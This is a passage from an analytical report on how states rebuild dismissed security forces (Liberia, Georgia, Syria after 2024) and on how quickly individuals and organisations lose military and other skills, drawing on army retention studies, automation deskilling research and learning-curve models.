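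People who passed vetting still needed experience of command, so a Nigerian general led Liberia's new army until 2014, when a Liberian took over. Other West African officers filled senior posts while Liberians learned the work. The UN kept order with as many as 15,000 troops, seven or eight for every soldier in the planned Liberian army.

A year after recruitment began, only the first class of about a hundred soldiers had graduated. After five years Liberia had its 2,000 soldiers in two infantry battalions, still under foreign command and with American mentors. In 2013 it sent a platoon to join peacekeepers in Mali. The UN handed responsibility for security back to the government in June 2016, about ten years after recruitment began, and the last peacekeepers left Liberia in 2018.

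Liberia's new army never had to fight a war, so nobody knows how well it would have done. It grew slowly, partly by choice. Liberia could afford few soldiers, and the UN's presence allowed it to reject most applicants.

### Georgia

Georgia's traffic police lived largely on bribes. In the summer of 2004, some months after the peaceful revolution that brought Mikheil Saakashvili to power, the government abolished the whole service. Accounts usually put the number of people dismissed at about 15,000, which may include other police dismissed in the same reform. The dismissed officers received two months' pay and an amnesty for past corruption, and they organised no serious resistance.

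A new patrol police force started work in Tbilisi that August and then spread to the rest of the country. It began with around 2,000 officers and was much smaller than the service it replaced. Most of the officers had never been in the police and received only a short training course. The government paid them several times as much as their predecessors, gave them new cars and uniforms, and dismissed those who took bribes. Young officials close to Saakashvili ran the reform from the Interior Ministry.

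For some weeks much of the country had no traffic police, and drivers managed without them. The army, the criminal police and the security service continued to work, though the government reorganised them too. Within a year the patrol police were answering emergency calls as well as controlling traffic. After five years, opinion polls showed that the police, once among the least trusted institutions in Georgia, were among the most trusted. In 2014 the patrol police were still working normally, although Saakashvili's party had lost power two years earlier.

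Georgia is the best example of how a state does not always need many years to replace a dismissed force. The replacement worked partly because the old service had done little good. Georgia lost few useful skills and got rid of a network of bribe-takers who would have corrupted new recruits. The government also had foreign money, wide public support and no armed enemy on the streets of the capital.

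### Why patrol police are quicker to replace than an army

The nature of patrol work also made Georgia's reform easier. Two officers in a car can stop a speeding driver on their first day without help from any other crew. If half the crews are ready, the city gets about half its patrols. When one crew makes a mistake, the others can carry on, and the ministry can replace that crew the next morning.

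Most army operations cannot be divided in this way. The cordon described in the first section needed four companies to arrive together. If each new team in either force has an 80% chance of doing its job properly, 80 of every 100 patrol crews do useful work, but the chance that all four companies arrive is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the operation also needs a sound plan, working radios, a fuel convoy and an escort for the prisoners, each with the same 80% chance, the chance that everything works is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

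Suppose that training and experience raise the figure for each team from 80% to 95%. The patrol police would do about a fifth more useful work, but the cordon's chance of success would rise from 17% to 66%. This calculation exaggerates the difference because it assumes that failures are independent and that commanders never work around them. It still explains why inexperience harms an army much more than a traffic service.

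Some police work is more like an army's. Detectives need informants and files that take years to build, and riot squads have to move together. Haiti's police were also mostly new recruits. Within a year they could direct traffic and arrest pickpockets, but they failed when armed groups attacked whole towns, because holding a town required reserves, transport and commanders who could coordinate several units. How quickly a state can replace its police therefore depends on whether they face individual offenders or organised opponents.

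### Syria: an army built by the victors

In December 2024 rebels led by the Islamist movement Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) reached Damascus in less than two weeks, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow. On 29 January 2025 the rebels' joint command dissolved his armed forces and security agencies, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). HTS and dozens of other rebel groups also formally dissolved themselves and pledged to join a new army. HTS's leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, became interim president.

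Formally, this resembled what the Coalition Provisional Authority had done in Iraq, but Sharaa already had an armed organisation. HTS had governed the north-western province of Idlib since 2017. The Syrian researcher Qusay Jukhadar, quoted by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, says that HTS had a military academy, artillery and tank branches, signallers and military planners, and that it became the core of the new army. Murhaf Abu Qasra, who had led its military wing, became defence minister. HTS members filled the role of a retained core, although they came from the old army's enemies. Syria's rebuilding therefore began several years before the dissolution, so its army in 2026 is poor evidence of what a state starting from nothing can do within two years.

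The new ministry brought in other rebel groups by renaming them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The New Syrian Army* (2025) explains that the government accepted whole militias because it needed cohesive units immediately, and as a result has only weak control over some of them. By September 2025 the army had 20 active divisions. Former HTS commanders held about a third of the command positions, the largest share of any group.

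In *An Army of “Sons of the Regions”*, a study for the Carnegie Middle East Center, Khaddour (2026) counts more than sixty armed groups in these divisions. The defence minister puts the total at over 130, presumably because he includes smaller groups. Khaddour estimates that roughly half the divisions have commanders or core groups from the region where they are stationed. Ahrar al-Sharqiyah, a group from eastern Syria, became the 86th Division and returned to the east under one of its old commanders. Mohammed al-Jassem, known as Abu Amsha, commands the 62nd Division, in which several of his relatives hold brigade-level posts.

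The occupation authority in Iraq, by contrast, had hired former soldiers one at a time and refused to bring back their units. Syria preserved working units whose soldiers knew and trusted their officers, which gave the government a usable force immediately. But each unit kept the routines and loyalties of its faction, and the army had few of its own.

The government in Damascus had also lost its means of supervising commanders. Under Assad, officers of the Military Intelligence Directorate watched every divisional commander and reported to the capital through a separate channel. Khaddour finds that the new authorities dismantled this system without replacing it, so they have to negotiate with some of their own generals. UA.News' *Syria creates Capital Security Service for Damascus* reports that the government created the service in October 2026. Its stated task is to find hostile cells in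 the city, not to supervise division commanders.

### Syria: the missing officers

The new army took back very few of the officers who had stayed with Assad until the end. ČT24 puts the number of Alawite officers, who belong to the same religious minority as Assad, at 70,000 and says the great majority will never return. The figure comes from its Middle East correspondent, Andreas Papadopulos, who cites no source for it. Syria had roughly 300,000 people under arms before the civil war, so nearly one in four would have been an Alawite officer, before counting officers from other communities. Papadopulos may have included sergeants and other career soldiers, or the figure may be too high. No reliable count of the excluded officers seems to exist.

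Better figures exist for officers who deserted Assad's army during the war. *Toward a Unified National Army* (2026), by the Omran Center for Strategic Studies, a think tank in Damascus, cites them from the defence ministry. About 2,200 defectors stayed with the rebel groups, and more than half were back in service by late 2025. The ministry had interviewed another 3,000 who took no further part in the fighting, and about 2,000 of them had returned to service. It also expected around 4,000 applications from former sergeants and other non-commissioned officers.

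The ministry had therefore recovered at least 3,100 trained officers within a year. Spread evenly across the 20 divisions, that is 155 each, enough for almost 4,000 men per division at the German army's 1920s ratio of one officer to 25 men. Most modern armies have a much higher proportion of officers. The defectors are still a substantial group. A captain who left at 30 in 2012 was 43 in 2025, young enough to command a battalion, but he had probably missed the years in which he would have learned how.

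The most senior defectors were too old or too far removed from the new leaders to command. In March 2026 the defence ministry put five of them on an advisory committee with no clear powers, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *لجنة استشارية عليا في وزارة الدفاع السورية بمهام غامضة*. One of them is General Mohammad al-Haj Ali, born in 1954, who ran the National Defence College until he defected in 2012. He knows how to train senior officers, which the new army badly needs, but others decide whether to use his advice.

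In Syria, rebel commanders without formal training took most of the important posts, often with ranks the new leadership had granted them as exceptions. Under the ministry's rules, they must complete a course at the military academy and start as second lieutenants. The ministry can then promote them quickly according to their results, their years of fighting and the rank their post requires. In March 2026 it began assessing thousands of officers in command posts, and those without academy training would then take courses, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports.

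Skills such as flying fighter aircraft are much harder to find among former rebels, who had no such aircraft. In September 2026 the Syrian authorities arrested nine of Assad's pilots, accusing them of air strikes on civilians. The nine had logged more than 3,200 flight hours and sorties, or about 355 each, according to an official figure cited in Arab News' *Syrian authorities arrest 9 ex-pilots accused of attacks on civilians during war*. Syria is prosecuting some of its former pilots, whereas Turkey tried to force its own to return.

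In the opinion article *Syria Is Purging Assad's Air Force*, Ayoub warns that such arrests could weaken the air force's institutional memory. He also reports that more than 1,000 cadets graduated from its academy in July 2026. They will need years to gain comparable experience, but the government could hardly have recalled men it suspects of bombing its supporters.

Other former officers fought the new state. In August 2026 security forces killed Firas Hammoud, a commander in Assad's elite Tiger Forces. State television said he had led a mutiny of the old regime's supporters in 2025 (The National, *Syrian security forces kill high-profile Assad-era commander in raid*, 2026).

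### Syria: the killings of March and July 2025

On 6 March 2025, fighters loyal to the old regime attacked the new security forces along the coast, where many Alawites live. The government sent reinforcements, and armed men from several units then killed Alawite civilians in many towns. UN investigators estimated that about 1,400 people were killed. In July, government forces entered the southern province of Suwayda after fighting between Druze militias and Bedouin tribes, and many civilians died. ČT24 reports that thousands of civilians died in the two episodes combined.

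Government investigators blamed individual soldiers and a lack of institutional supervision, but UN investigators described the violence in both places as systematic. The EUAA names four groups over which Sharaa had relatively limited control, including Abu Amsha's group and Ahrar al-Sharqiyah, and says such groups took part in the March killings. All four had belonged to a coalition that Turkey armed and paid during the war.

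The government's reliance on undisciplined units contributed to these killings, and it relied on them partly because it had no other army to send. Keeping Assad's army would not necessarily have been safer, since his forces had killed far more civilians during the war and officers from that army helped start the fighting in March. A slower integration might have avoided some of the deaths, but it would have left Sharaa with fewer soldiers while armed opponents were still active.

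The killings also made recruitment harder. The Institute for the Study of War finds that abusive units destroyed whole communities' trust in the new government. By the end of 2025 Damascus had made no progress in integrating the Druze militias, and most of Suwayda was still outside its control in February 2026. As in Iraq after 2003, some experienced fighters would not serve under the government, and in Syria the new army's own conduct had made them less willing.

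### Syria: the Kurdish forces and the five corps

The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led army that had fought the Islamic State alongside the United States, controlled north-eastern Syria. In March 2025 the SDF agreed to join the new state by the end of the year, but neither side carried out the agreement. Fighting began in Aleppo on 6 January 2026, and within about six weeks the government had taken all of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor provinces and much of Hasakah.

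The campaign was the first large test of the army, a year after the dissolution. The Omran Center for Strategic Studies praises its careful planning, safe corridors for civilians and notably better discipline. That judgment is rather generous, and Human Rights Watch, in a report cited by the EUAA, found civilian protection lacking. The SDF had lost the support of many Arab allies, which made the government's task easier. The army could evidently take territory from an opponent whose coalition was breaking up, but most of its fighters had already learned to fight in the years of war before 2025.

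The terms of integration changed with the fighting. Under a ceasefire on 18 January, SDF members were to join the government's forces as individuals. A second agreement on 30 January allowed them to join as units, with three brigades in Hasakah province and one in Kobane. By early May officials had announced that all four brigades were part of the army, and on 25 August the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced that the force had dissolved. Papadopulos told ČT24 that only about 12,000 of the SDF's 35,000 fighters had joined, again without giving a source. The brigades will serve in the region the SDF used to govern, which Khaddour argues contradicts the idea of a national army.

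The ministry also began to break up the units it had accepted in 2025. In late June 2026 Syrian media reported that it was grouping the army into five regional corps, a level of command above the divisions. In August it removed three wartime commanders who were under American sanctions, according to *Syria removes three civil war-era commanders in army shake-up* (Bigot, 2026). Some commanders, including Abu Amsha, resisted plans to merge or dismantle their forces. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported that the ministry was making Abu Amsha deputy commander of a corps in central Syria. If he gives up his division for the post, he will have fewer soldiers under his direct command, even though the move sounds like a promotion.

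By September, dismantling the factions had become the hardest part of building the army, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria's New Army* (2026). The ministry was moving fighters into other formations so that the old groups could not keep their structures. An informed source told the newspaper that Turkey was helping to dismantle groups it had once supported. Syria's foreign minister said that month that the government had integrated the armed factions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Syria integrates armed factions into national army*. But integration was unfinished, and Asharq Al-Awsat reports that some divisions still kept much of their former structure.

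Khaddour thinks that the state now depends on decentralised armed units to survive and that Damascus may never be able to disband them. The political scientist Jérôme Drevon, who has spent years interviewing HTS leaders, is more optimistic. Angle Anchor Voice's *Where Did All the Jihadis Go?* summarises his argument that the state gave commanders ranks and salaries as individuals but gave their organisations no seats, quotas or guarantees. An officer whose promotion depends on the ministry has less reason to obey his old faction.

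Khaddour published his study on 1 June, before the summer's changes, which fit Drevon's account better. But much of the evidence for these changes comes from unnamed sources in or near the government. The evidence would be more convincing if a division obeyed an order that harmed its home region or its former leader.

The Institute for the Study of War expects Sharaa to have much less outside support for reform in Syria than Iraqi leaders had in the late 2000s, when American officers could reward capable commanders. It says the Iraqi reforms faltered badly once the Americans could no longer do this. Turkey and Saudi Arabia train some Syrian officer cadets, and Turkey signed a defence agreement with Damascus in August 2025.

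### The cases compared

The table counts years from the start of rebuilding, which came ten years after surrender for West Germany and five for Japan.

| Case | Main source of new leaders | Who kept order meanwhile | After about 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, from 1995 | Civilians, some former officers | American, then UN troops | About 5,000 police on patrol, with UN support | Shrinking and politicised police | Police again dependent on UN troops |
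| Liberia, from 2006 | Foreign officers, then new Liberian ones | UN troops | About 100 trained soldiers | Two battalions under foreign command | Liberian command; UN handing over security |
| Georgia, from 2004 | Young officials and new recruits | Other police and the army | Working patrol police | High public trust | Still working after a change of government |
| Syria, from 2025 | HTS and other rebel commanders | The victorious rebel groups | Offensive against the SDF; weak control of some units | Not yet known | Not yet known |
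| West Germany, from 1955 | Wartime officers | Allied troops | About 66,000 men | More than three divisions | Twelve divisions |
| Japan, from 1950 | Civilians, then former officers | American troops | About 75,000 men, starting battalion training | Ground Self-Defense Force, under American protection | No war to test it |

Georgia shows that a state does not always need a decade to replace a dismissed force. Haiti and Syria suggest that keeping out the old officers does not necessarily produce a disciplined one.

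These cases are not a random sample, and the forces had different tasks, so averaging their rebuilding times would not show how long rebuilding usually takes. A traffic service with public trust and an army with two untested battalions cannot be compared on one scale. The most dramatic successes and failures also attract the most study, so a list of well-known cases probably overstates how much results vary.

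The effect of excluding veterans is also difficult to isolate. Haiti and Liberia were both poor and recruited mostly new people. The UN kept troops in Liberia for almost fifteen years, and the country did not return to war. In Haiti, the first UN soldiers left within three years, and the police collapsed in 2004. This suggests outside protection matters a great deal, but Liberia had also ended its war with a general peace agreement, while Haiti's political conflict continued. A fair test would need many more pairs of countries that differed mainly in how long peacekeepers stayed.

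In all six cases, another armed force held the country while the new one was forming. None of them shows how a government would rebuild its police or army without foreign troops or an organised force of its own to rely on.

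## How fast individuals lose military and other skills

West Germany gave senior posts to officers who had not served for ten years, and Haiti's revived army chose commanders who had last served 22 years earlier. Both governments assumed that these men could still do the job or quickly relearn it. Researchers can test part of that assumption by measuring skill decay, which is how much of a trained skill a person loses through lack of use. The American army has run several such tests because its war plans depended on calling up former soldiers.

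### Performance on the first day and time to relearn

In the usual experiment, researchers train people, test them, and test them again after a known period without practice. The drop between the two scores is the decay. It shows how useful a returning soldier would be if fighting started the day he returned, but not how long he would need to regain his old standard.

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first systematic experiments on forgetting, which measured the time needed to relearn. His "savings" score is the share of the original learning time saved when relearning. Someone who took 30 hours to learn a set of tasks and 6 hours to recover them has a score of 80%, even if he failed every test on his first day back. Relearning time matters most to a state with a month's warning, but a state facing a mutiny tonight needs to know how well its soldiers would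 perform on that first day.

Military planners have often assumed that people who have forgotten the most also take the longest to relearn. Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, found little evidence for or against this. The American army nevertheless planned its courses based only on how long ago soldiers had left. Those who had left within the past 12 to 18 months would get about two weeks of training. The others would get a four-week refresher or retrain for a different job, which could take several months.

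### Why some skills last longer

Soldiers practise many continuous physical skills, such as steering or keeping a sight on a moving target, far beyond the point at which they first learn them. Psychologists call this overlearning, and it slows forgetting. An army driver, for example, corrects the wheel hundreds of times an hour as he drifts towards the edge of the road, so by the time he leaves the army he has had far more practice than he needed to learn to drive.

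A procedure with many separate steps is easier to forget. Completing one step may give no hint of the next, and one omission can spoil the result. The chances multiply, so a soldier who is 95% likely to remember each of twelve steps is only 54% likely to remember them all. A checklist helps a great deal because he no longer has to remember the order.

*Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options*, a review for RAND by Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues (1986), found that people generally lost procedures, the order of steps and the ability to finish within a time limit quickly. They kept continuous movements, accuracy and tasks supported by written aids for longer. But the tests covered less than a year without practice, while the reservists the army was relying on might have to keep their skills for up to six years. Fewer than 5% of the enlisted reservists in this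 group were getting any refresher training.

### The soldiers called up in 1991

Those reservists belonged to the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of former soldiers who still owed the army some years of service but had no unit and usually did no training. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the army called up about 20,000 of them, choosing people who had entered the reserve within the previous 12 months.

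*The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation Desert Storm* (Terry, Evans and colleagues, 1992) surveyed 2,641 of the infantrymen at Fort Benning, Georgia. On average, they had served for about three years and been out for six months. Their fitness had suffered most visibly. Only 51% of one company and 66% of another passed the whole fitness test without training beforehand, and they had more trouble with the two-mile run than with push-ups or sit-ups. They did well with weapons. After refresher training, a high proportion qualified, and their companies compared favourably with companies of new trainees.

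An earlier study by Wisher and three co-authors used test scores from seven bases and covered many military jobs. They found that job knowledge, as measured by written tests, declined mostly within the first six months, while weapons skill declined mostly after ten months. This fits the idea that well-practised physical skills last longer. But few of these soldiers had been out for much more than a year, so the study could measure only the start of any decline in shooting. It also found more decay among tank crews and combat engineers than among infantrymen, mechanics and supply soldiers.

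### The company of 241 infantrymen

One company at Fort Benning received much closer attention. Evans (1992), in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*, followed its 241 light infantrymen from arrival through refresher training to departure. He used five measures of performance:

- points on the fitness test;
- hits with a light machine gun at ten metres;
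- hits with the same gun at night;
- the number of rounds a man needed to adjust his rifle sights;
- hits in the rifle qualification test.

Most of the men performed well and showed little apparent decay except in fitness, which the army had tested under poor conditions. Time in the reserve was generally unrelated to performance. Men who had practised a task more recently or more often tended to do it better, as did those who had come straight from an active unit. These results are compatible because a man who left the army six months ago might have last fired a machine gun two years ago.

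Evans collected his scores during the refresher training, so they show what the men could do with instructors beside them but are little evidence of what they could do on the first morning. The company's results are good evidence that infantrymen with several years' service can shoot competently again soon after a short absence, but no evidence that they could do the same after five years.

The men in the company who had seen combat in Panama in 1989 thought they needed less training than the others did, but were much less keen to go to a combat zone. *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up* (Steinberg, 1991) reports a wider survey of 3,051 people in the call-up, 61% of whom had felt negative about the recall when their notice arrived. The proportion did not vary with how long they had been out of active service.

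### The combat engineers of 1993

The best data on longer absences come from an exercise the army held at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, two years after the war. The participants were volunteers, who were probably keener than the average recalled soldier. They had been away from active duty for between seven months and more than ten years. Wisher and colleagues studied 76 combat engineers, half of whom had served at least one full tour. The others had been on active duty only for their initial training, which took three to nine months, and had then joined the National Guard or a reserve unit.

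The engineers sat a written test on arrival, trained for five days and then sat an equivalent test. Their days ran from 4.30 a.m. to 10 p.m. They spent two days on fitness, rifle shooting and general soldiering, and three on 18 engineering tasks, such as tying knots, assembling part of a bridge, preparing explosive charges, and laying and removing mines.

On questions about the tasks they practised, their average score rose from 62.2% to 74.1%. On questions about engineering and soldiering tasks outside the course, it stayed at about 48%, so the gain came from the training rather than from taking a second test. A group of 597 serving engineers had averaged 72% on the same material at the end of their initial training and 76% at the end of their first tour, but the comparison is rough because the serving engineers had higher aptitude scores.

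Nobody recorded a full set of practical scores on arrival, but the instructors let anyone who felt ready take each practical test before the training. Very few volunteered, and those who did generally failed. After the training, engineers with a full tour completed 84.8% of the tasks without help, and those with only initial training completed 80.5%. With prompting from instructors, the figures rose to 97% and 94%. Wisher and colleagues doubted that someone who needed a lot of prompting could repeat the task unaided later, but they did not retest anyone.

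Previous service and general aptitude mattered much more than time away. Soldiers counted as proficient if they answered at least 70% of the questions on the practised tasks correctly. "Higher aptitude" in the table means a score at or above the 50th percentile on the army's entrance test.

| Engineers | Number | Proficient on arrival | Proficient after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 18 | 78% | 100% |
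| Full tour, lower aptitude | 18 | 44% | 50% |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 12 | 25% | 83% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 22 | 9% | 36% |

The higher-aptitude men with only initial training scored lower on the first day than the lower-aptitude men who had served a full tour, but five days later they were well ahead. An army that selected men by their first-day scores would have chosen the wrong group, at least for a war that began a week later. The samples are very small, but this is a clear example of how the people who perform best on the first day may not be the ones who relearn fastest.

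The researchers compared the engineers who had been out of the army for up to 24 months, for 25 to 48 months and for longer. They found that time away had no systematic effect on written scores before or after training, or on the practical tests. They concluded that the army should stop selecting people by time since separation alone, and should consider men who had been out for up to 36 months if they had the right service record and aptitude.

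The 36 months is a recommended window, and the researchers did not find that skill dropped at that point, so the result is weaker than "skills last three years". Some groups were also so small that the study could easily have missed a real decline. Among the lower-aptitude men with only initial training, those out for up to two years did 81% of practical tasks without help and those out for more than four years did 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate regression analysis in the report's appendix, however, months since release did help predict the written scores after training.

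Only about 17 of the 76 engineers had been away from active duty for more than eight years, and some of those had presumably trained part-time with a reserve unit during some of that time. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about absences of ten years and none about absences of twenty.

### What 178 results show about time without practice

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) statistically pooled results from about 50 articles in their meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. After removing 11 extreme results, they had 178 left, covering 8,719 people.

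Each result is an effect size, which is the change in average score from the end of training to after the break, divided by the standard deviation. A value of −1 means that the average person after the break scores better than only about 16% of people did at the end of training.

| Time without practice | Results | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 45 | About 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 3,325 | −1.01 |
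| 8–14 days | 13 | 680 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 766 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 2,656 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 302 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 670 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 275 | −1.27 |

These losses are large, but they do not grow steadily with time. People had apparently lost less after one to three months than after a week. Each row combines different people doing different tasks, so the table does not track a single group. Half of the results come from breaks of a week or less, and only three from breaks of more than a year. About 88% are from laboratory studies, in which volunteers typically have much less practice than a soldier gets in a full tour. No one could reliably use this table to estimate losses after ten years.

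The article's interpretation of the last row is also misleading. It gives the effect as −1.4, although the detailed results show −1.27, and concludes that the average person was performing at less than 92% of his earlier level. An effect of −1.4 means that 92% of people had scored higher at the end of training than the average person did later. The number of points lost depends on how widely scores vary. If the average was 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of −1.27 would lower it to about 67. With a standard deviation of 3, it would fall only to about 76.

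The meta-analysis supports part of the usual view about which skills last. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones, with effects of −0.75 and −1.15. But it also declined less on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps than on continuous tasks (−0.71 against −1.04), the opposite of what Arthur and colleagues had predicted and of what Bodilly and colleagues had found in their review.

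Part of the explanation may be that the researchers counted problem solving as a continuous task, along with tracking a moving target. They also pooled all lengths of break for this comparison, so the continuous tasks may have had longer breaks. It is fairly safe to say that well-practised physical skills last longer than mental ones, but less safe to say that continuous skills always outlast procedures.

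People may lose more skill when they return to different conditions. When the second test used a different setting or procedure, the effect was −2.07, compared with −0.94 when conditions matched. Only four results involved a change of conditions, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. It is still relevant to former soldiers, who may return to new radios, new vehicles and unfamiliar colleagues.

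### Predicting how long a task will last

Armies cannot test every task after every possible break. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) explains how to use the features of a task to estimate how much of a skill soldiers will lose. The user answers a series of questions about the task and adds up the points for the answers. The total predicts the percentage of soldiers in a unit who could still do the task correctly after a given number of months without practice, assuming all could do it at the start.

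The questions cover how many steps the task has, whether their order is fixed and whether the soldier can tell that he has done each one correctly. They also cover how much he must memorise, how hard he must think, how much physical control he needs, whether he has a written aid and whether there is a time limit.

To put on a gas mask, for example, a soldier holds his breath, takes off his helmet, pulls the mask out of its carrier, fits it, clears it and checks the seal. The task is harder to retain because the steps have a fixed order and a time limit of a few seconds, and he cannot stop to read a checklist. But there are only about half a dozen steps, he has few facts to memorise and almost nothing to decide, and he notices at once if the mask leaks. The task also needs moderate physical control, as do the tasks that soldiers remember best. The method would therefore rate this task as easier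 to retain than a long procedure in which mistakes go unnoticed.

Drill sergeants in the 1993 exercise rated how much training the soldiers needed on each of 12 general tasks, from 0 for none to 3 for full training. The mask had the lowest average, 0.5, and setting up a Claymore mine had the highest, 2.5. The mask's rating agrees with the prediction, but this is only a rough check because the sergeants were rating the training they gave rather than the skill the soldiers had lost.

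*Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training* (Sayala, Carey and Stoloff, 2010) describes how the American navy later adapted the method. Scores in the navy's version ran from 65, for skills that fade most, to 187, for those that fade least. A skill scoring 120 had an estimated 40% chance of being one that experts rated very likely to decay after six months without use. The experts thought most of the roughly 100 skills they examined were unlikely to fade much, but they rated every skill that sailors used less than once a year very likely to decay.

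The scores agreed fairly well with the experts' judgments, with a correlation of −0.70 at six months. But the same panels supplied both the task ratings and the judgments, so the agreement shows only that the panels' views were consistent. Nobody had yet tested whether the sailors lost those skills.

### Skills lost while a machine does the work

All of these studies concern people who stopped doing a job. A pilot who supervises an autopilot still goes to work every day and keeps his licence, but he may rarely fly by hand. There is no date of separation from which to measure any loss of skill, and he may not notice the loss until the autopilot fails.

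In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

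Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on also tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that pilots who keep following the flight may retain more skill than those who wait for an alarm. But the study had only 16 pilots and no record of how well they had flown before using the automation. It shows which skills were weak when tested, but doesn't prove that automation had weakened them.

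*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The AI helped doctors spot growths in the bowel, and once it was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had its help. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

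Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

There are other possible explanations, however. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI arrived, and the two groups may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment missed. The centres also carried out 74% more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first (1,382, including those done with AI), and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI arrived, which suggests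 that something besides lost skill had changed.

The doctors also still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI. Doctors with such long experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months while practising that often. They may instead have started to search less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out. They might break that habit much faster than they could relearn a lost skill, but the study was too short to show whether they would.

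A faction that automated its security forces might keep some officers to supervise the machines and to train others if the system failed. Judging by the pilots, these officers might still handle a weapon well after several years but have more trouble working out what was happening without the display. To stay ready, they would probably need regular exercises with the machines switched off, in addition to their supervisory work.

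### Command and obedience

The tests of former soldiers mostly measured individual skills, such as handling a rifle or a mine and answering written questions. All 18 tasks in the engineer study came from the army's lowest skill level. In Steinberg's survey of the 1991 call-up, 14% of the respondents whose rank she knew were sergeants or other non-commissioned officers, and fewer than 1% were commissioned officers. Neither the infantry study nor the engineer study tested whether a recalled sergeant could still lead a squad or a recalled major could still plan an operation and change the plan when it went wrong.

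It is hard to guess how quickly such judgment fades. The larger losses on mental tasks in the meta-analysis and the pilots' difficulties suggest that planning might decline faster than shooting. But a colonel has practised planning for perhaps twenty years, while a laboratory volunteer may have learned a task in an afternoon. So much overlearning could preserve his judgment for a very long time, although his knowledge of current equipment and of which subordinates he can rely on would soon be out of date.

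The ability to make others obey is even harder to test because much of it comes from outside the individual. Soldiers obey a colonel partly because he is good at his job, but also because he can promote or punish them and because they expect the men beside them to obey too. When Order 2 cancelled every rank in the Iraqi army, a colonel immediately lost his authority but kept his skills. A simulator could test whether he still planned well, but not whether anyone would carry out his plans.

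Historical cases don't fill this gap, since even West Germany's returning officers never had to lead their new divisions in a war. A better test would have former company commanders who left the army one, five and ten years ago lead the same serving company through the same field exercise. Researchers could then compare their first attempts with those of serving officers and count how many exercises each former commander needed to catch up.

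## How fast organisations lose what they know

A battalion whose soldiers still shoot well can be unable to seal off a town because the staff who planned its routes have scattered. Tests of individual soldiers cannot measure this loss. Economists have measured something similar in factories, using the hours of work that go into each ship or aircraft as a monthly record of how well the whole organisation works.

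### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 the American engineer T. P. Wright noticed that an aircraft took less labour to build the more aircraft a factory had already built. Economists usually write this learning curve as

L = A × E^(−b)

where L is the labour needed for the next unit, E is the number built so far, A is the labour for the first unit and b describes how fast the factory learns. Engineers came to expect a fall of 20% each time total output doubled, which corresponds to a b of 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Some products improve more slowly. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, estimated that the cost of two American fighters, the F/A-18E/F and the F-22A, fell by about 14% per doubling and that of the F-35A by only about 9%.

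In Wright's formula experience can only grow. A factory that built a hundred aircraft and then closed for ten years would reopen as if it had finished the hundredth the day before. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple replaced total output with a stock of experience that wears away:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K is effective experience, q is new output, and λ is the retention rate, the share of accumulated experience still effective one period later. Suppose a shipyard has 100 units of experience and finishes 10 ships this month. If λ is 0.96, it starts next month with 106 units. If λ is 0.75, it starts with 85, so it becomes less capable even though it is working at full speed.

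With no new output, experience simply shrinks by the same proportion every month. The last column of the table assumes Wright's 20% curve.

| Monthly λ | Left after 3 months | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Labour for the next unit after 1 year (before the stop = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 42% | 3% | Almost nothing | 304 |
| 0.90 | 73% | 28% | 0.2% | 150 |
| 0.96 | 88% | 61% | 9% | 117 |
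| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

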